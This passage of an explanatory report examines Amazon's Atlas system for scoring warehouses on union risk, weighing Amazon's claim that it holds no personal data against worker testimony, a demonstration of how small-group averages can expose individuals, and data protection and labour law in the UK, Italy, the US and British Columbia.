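Amazon can also respond to a union drive by changing how its software manages people. *Weaponizing the Workplace*, a study by Northwestern University researcher Teke Wiggin, examines this at the BHM1 warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, during the campaign before the 2021 union vote. Amazon later placed BHM1 in Tier 2. Wiggin used dozens of interviews with workers and documents requested from the National Labor Relations Board under freedom of information law, according to Boguslaw, a reporter writing in the political magazine The American Prospect.

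Amazon normally used software to set and enforce work quotas at the warehouse, and missing a quota could lead to automatic dismissal. Wiggin found that during the campaign the company enforced quotas and rules less strictly and removed the automatic dismissals. It also brought many human resources managers onto the warehouse floor after the union complained that the department was unresponsive and robotic. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting".

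Other parts of the system became more intrusive. Amazon sent anti-union messages to workers' phones through the app they used for shifts, overtime and pay records, so the messages were hard to avoid. Workers also got questions on their workplace devices that they believed were meant to gauge support for unions.

Boguslaw points out that a company can quickly relax quotas for thousands of people by changing a software setting, then restore them after the union vote. Something similar may have happened at YVR2, where heise online lists suddenly less harsh working conditions as part of Amazon's campaign. If Amazon did this at a warehouse with a low Atlas score, workers might post fewer complaints and give better survey answers, which could raise the score without any lasting improvement in conditions.

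Wiggin's evidence shows what workers experienced better than it shows why Amazon acted. Workers can say that managers stopped enforcing a quota, but they may not know who decided that or whether a quieter season was part of the reason. Workers who agree to an interview may also have stronger views than those who do not. Labour board records have a similar bias because they come largely from disputes. An Amazon spokesperson responded to the study's claims in The Register, a technology news site, according to Northwestern University's *Teke Wiggin in The American Prospect, The Register, and ASA Podcast* (2025).

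The study also cannot show how many votes the changes moved, because Amazon held compulsory meetings, sent messages and eased discipline during the same campaign, and there was no comparable warehouse where it did only some of these things. For the same reason, the union's heavy defeat does not support Boguslaw's claim that it proves the system of surveillance and discipline "is highly effective". The 2,536 votes for and against the union came from only about 43 per cent of the 5,867 eligible workers, so the count leaves out the views of most of the workforce.

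Wiggin studied one warehouse, about three years before the date of the Atlas data. The study shows that Amazon could quickly loosen or tighten working conditions during a union drive. Only Amazon's list of standard actions, if it has one, could confirm whether Amazon now tells managers at Tier 2 warehouses to do so.

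## Whether scoring a building means monitoring its workers

Amazon denies that Atlas is "individual employee monitoring or surveillance". A spokesperson told Breese, "This is site/building level activity only." The spokesperson denied that Amazon tracks individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership, or any "personal data", and said the company does not use Atlas to monitor dissent. Amazon says the tool helps it "understand where associates need more support" and address the issues they raise.

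Published evidence supports the claim that Amazon scores buildings, not people. The claim about personal data is much harder to accept because it depends on what Amazon does with workers' records before calculating a score.

### The case for Amazon's reply

Large employers routinely survey their staff and compare the results between sites, and few people would call that spying. They also have to know when each employee started and who has been injured. A company can combine these records for each building to learn where the fans are broken or the supervisors are disliked, without learning who complained.

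It is hard to learn about one person from the average of a large group. Suppose 400 workers at a warehouse answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. If one of them switches from 5 to 1, the average falls by 0.01. A manager could not tell from the average that anyone had changed their answer, let alone who.

Reporters' accounts of the site lists also favour Amazon. They describe scores, tiers, complaints and organising groups. Where workers were organising without an outside union, Amazon wrote "Internal Activists". No reporter mentions a named worker in the spreadsheets. Most of these reporters are critical of Amazon and would probably have mentioned that a worker was named, even if they withheld the name to protect the worker.

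### The objections of a union organiser, a worker and a lawyer

Rachel Fagan, the GMB organiser, told Breese it was "quite clear from these documents that these sites are being monitored for union activity". This complaint is about sites, so it is compatible with Amazon's statement that it works at building level. But Fagan also said Atlas "becomes more personal" than the surveillance Amazon is already known for. According to Novara Media, the GMB called the tools "Orwellian", and Fagan said the British public deserved to know if Amazon was using Atlas or similar systems in the UK.

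Garfield Hylton, a 62-year-old GMB member, receives and dispatches goods at the BHX4 warehouse near Coventry. He already knew that Amazon logs every product he scans and the seconds between scans, but he learned about Atlas from the union. "It's not right in a democracy," he told Breese. He argued that workers should decide for themselves whether to unionise, and that an employer who monitors them is "undermining a process deliberately and willfully".

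Hylton's objection holds even if Amazon cannot identify anyone. If the company knew only that discontent at BHX4 was rising, it could still time its meetings, concessions and hiring to weaken a union drive. Workers win or lose union recognition as a group, so information about the group is useful to an employer that opposes recognition. Amazon's reply therefore does not answer Hylton, though it may reassure a worker who is afraid of being singled out.

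Michael Newman, a lawyer at Leigh Day, took the use of the word "better" for high scores as proof that Amazon thinks unions are bad. He also told Breese that the file tells "a very different story" from Amazon's assertions that it does not try to stop workers from joining a union.

The contradiction may be smaller than Newman suggests. In a House of Commons committee hearing, the chair asked Amazon's Jennifer Kearney whether the company "basically" hated trade unions. She answered that "our preference is working directly with our employees". Amazon could hold that preference, and score its buildings accordingly, without preventing anyone from joining a union. The file is better evidence of the effort Amazon puts into that preference than of a ban on joining.

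### Building scores from individual records

The score describes a building, but much of the data behind it starts with particular people.

| Input | What Amazon starts with | Is it about a person at that stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | One employee's answer | Yes |
| Voice of the Associate (VOA) posts and upvotes | One worker's post or vote | Yes, if Amazon can tell whose it is |
| Reddit posts | A post under a username | Yes, if someone can link the username to a person |
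| Tenure, training and turnover | Each employee's start date, courses and leaving date | Yes |
| Injuries | A report of one incident | Usually |
| Organising events | A manager's report of what workers did | Yes, if the manager names or describes them |
| Temperature, minimum wage, local economy | Readings and public figures | No |

Amazon needs to know when each worker started to calculate a warehouse's average tenure, so the statement about personal data cannot be literally true of the whole company. It makes more sense as a claim about Atlas alone. Other Amazon systems might combine workers' records and send Atlas only summary figures, such as an average tenure of 14 months. Atlas could then contain no personal data even though Amazon used personal data to produce its inputs.

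One phrase in the file fits badly with Amazon's reply. Rosenblum quotes the company as telling managers that keyword analysis allows a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". That population is presumably smaller than the whole workforce, and could be a night shift of 300 people or a team of six. The phrase suggests that managers can look at groups within a building, though it doesn't prove that they can find individuals.

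A building's risk can also affect how Amazon treats individuals there. Rosenblum reports that four Tier 1 warehouses were marked in the spreadsheet as having a high enough threat of union activity to justify sending the rapid response team. This is the closest published link between an entry in the lists and a particular action. At YVR2, where Amazon also sent that team, visiting managers questioned workers one to one. If managers did the same at the four warehouses, the response would have felt personal to workers there, however Amazon had calculated the risk.

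### How an average can reveal one person's view

An average protects people much less when the group is small. Suppose Amazon asks a team of five on Monday and Tuesday whether their manager treats people fairly, and they answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One member, Sam, is off on Tuesday.

| Invented example | People answering | Average | Sum of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
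| Monday | 5 | 3.8 | 19 |
| Tuesday, without Sam | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |

If the other four gave the same answers on both days, Sam's answer on Monday was 19 − 18 = 1, the lowest possible. The manager can work this out from just the two averages and the shift rota. Sometimes a single average is enough. If the team average is 1.0, everyone gave the lowest answer.

The usual way to protect individual workers in group reports is to set a minimum group size. A decision by Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy, 2026) describes a company that offered employers a weekly report on staff stress, but produced it only if at least ten workers had the company's software plug-in switched on at the same time.

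A minimum of ten people helps, but it does not always prevent someone from working out one person's answer by subtraction. If 11 people average 3.8 on one day, to one decimal place, and ten of them average 4.1 on the next, the totals must be 42 and 41. If those ten gave the same answers both days, the missing person again answered 1. A company could prevent this by rounding more heavily or by refusing to show results for two groups that differ by only one person.

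The same trick would fail for a whole warehouse. Removing one person from 400 changes the average by at most about 0.01, and many other people would be absent or change their answers on the same day. The danger therefore depends on whether Amazon shows managers results for small groups, which is not publicly known.

Written comments can identify people without any calculation. If a worker posts about being the only woman on a loading dock at night, everyone on that shift will know who wrote it. Amazon recorded "Women's restrooms" as the complaint at SOR3 in Portland. That label applies to the whole building and doesn't identify anyone, but the comments behind it might identify the workers who wrote them.

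### How Amazon handles the underlying records

It is not known whether Amazon removes workers' identities from survey answers and posts before using them in Atlas. If Amazon deleted the names but kept an employee number with each answer, anyone with the staff list could still identify the worker. Atlas seems to need only the building, the date and the content of an answer, so Amazon could discard the rest.

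Nobody has reported how long Amazon keeps the records. To show a monthly trend, Amazon needs only last month's totals for each building, not the individual answers. It is also unclear who can see the original comments, although the offer of a "deep dive" suggests that some managers can see more than a score.

In February 2026, inspectors examined a different Amazon system at the company's warehouse in Passo Corese, Italy, north-east of Rome. The system prompted managers to talk to employees after absences, and managers typed notes about the conversations into each worker's record (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026*, 2026).

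Some notes concerned strikes and union activity. One manager wrote that a worker had "made extensive use of the strike", was definitely involved in a union and needed monitoring. Another manager recorded that a worker's strike-related absences had stopped after a conversation about them. Other notes described illnesses, separations and a relative's brain cancer.

Amazon's policy was to keep the records during a worker's employment and for up to ten years afterwards. Operations managers could see the data of everyone at their site, and the teams developing the software could see all of it in raw form. The Italian watchdog ordered Amazon to stop using such notes and to check every site in Italy that used the system. Amazon said it was examining the order "with the utmost attention" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data*, 2026).

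These notes show that Amazon managers recorded individual workers' union activity, which makes it hard to accept Amazon's denial as a statement about the whole company. They also show that an ordinary conversation about an absence can end up in a file that many people can read. They are not evidence about Atlas, because nobody has reported that they were used in a risk score, and the published Atlas lists do not cover Italy.

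### British data protection law

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, treats information as personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified, either directly by a name or indirectly by an employee number, for example. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO recommends checking whether someone could single out a person's records or link them with others. Data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote", according to the ICO's *About this guidance* (2025).

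An average for all of BHX4 should easily pass that test, but survey answers stored with employee numbers would not. Even if Amazon scored only buildings, it would still have to follow data protection law when it collected the answers and averaged them.

Trade union membership gets extra protection as "special category data", alongside health and religious belief. An employer that handles it needs a lawful basis, as for any personal data, and must also meet one of a further set of conditions. This applies even if the employer captures it incidentally. In *Data protection and monitoring workers*, the ICO gives the example of a bank that monitors all its email to prevent fraud. Because some messages may be to union representatives, the bank should meet one of these conditions before it starts monitoring.

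Amazon's collection of comments could raise the same problem. Most posts about heat or broken scanners reveal nothing about union membership, but a worker at BHX4 might write about being a GMB member. If Amazon can identify the writer, it is holding special category data, whether or not it sought that information. A record that a named employee had joined the union would be a clearer example of such data.

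The ICO expects employers to tell workers what information they collect and why, except in rare cases that justify covert monitoring. It also expects employers to consult workers or their unions beforehand, or record why they did not, and to keep the information no longer than they need it. Hylton's surprise at learning about Atlas suggests that Amazon had not explained it well, but does not prove a breach, because Amazon might have described the practice in a privacy notice he did not see.

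Workers can test Amazon's claim by making a subject access request, which generally obliges an employer to hand over the personal information it holds about them. If someone at BHX4 received their own Connections answers, that would show that Amazon stores the answers in a form it can trace to individuals, but not whether Atlas uses them in that form. An empty reply would be weaker evidence in Amazon's favour, because exemptions may apply.

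The ICO says all the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force. Its guidance on monitoring still lists union membership as special category data. UK Parliament (2026) lists new regulations on a code of practice for AI and automated decision-making, but does not say whether the code will cover systems that score workplaces.

### Labour law in the United States and British Columbia

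An employer can break labour law without identifying any worker, because the law's starting point is the effect on organising. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects workers who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they form a union. Employers may not spy on that activity or give workers the impression of spying, which is why Amazon's TIPS rules forbid it. Managers may still notice what workers do openly in front of them.

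It is less clear how these rules apply to software that collects comments. Managers are supposed to read VOA, so a worker who calls for a union there is acting fairly openly. Searching Reddit for signs of unrest at particular warehouses is harder to describe as noticing them by chance. No reported ruling decides whether Atlas breaks the rules.

Frerick and colleagues argue that federal labour law does not adequately protect workers from this kind of monitoring. They want the NLRB to presume that intrusive surveillance is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, and to allow surveillance only if the employer discloses it. They write for advocacy groups that want stronger rules, but their main concern applies directly to Atlas. Workers who fear detection may avoid organising, even if their employer never looks up who they are.

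British Columbia's labour code prohibits employers from interfering with the formation of a union. The province's Labour Relations Board applied this rule to Amazon's YVR2 warehouse, where managers had tried to gauge union support as part of a wider campaign. The level of support is a fact about the site, so Amazon cannot assume that gathering site-level information is always lawful. But the managers had asked workers one to one, which is more intrusive than an anonymous survey, and the Board has not ruled on Atlas.

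### Responses since October 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the ICO nor any parliamentary committee appears to have announced an inquiry into Atlas. The GMB has called for disclosure, but there are no reports of a formal complaint to the ICO.

The most relevant union action has been in Italy. On 5 December, three transport unions announced draft agreements with Amazon's Italian logistics business that include a ban on profiling workers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Amazon Italia Logistics* (2026). The agreements cover about 14,000 people and follow a July deal that barred Amazon from using video surveillance footage to discipline staff, according to il Giornale's *Da Amazon premi fino a 1.200 euro. E accordo sull'IA* (2026). Amazon said the technology agreement set out a shared framework for the tools it needs to run modern logistics centres.

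Neither newspaper mentions Atlas or gives the agreement's definition of profiling. If the ban covers only assessments of individual workers, Amazon could still score whole buildings. A broader ban on using workers' answers and posts to predict their behaviour would restrict the data a system like Atlas could use, even if it scored only warehouses.
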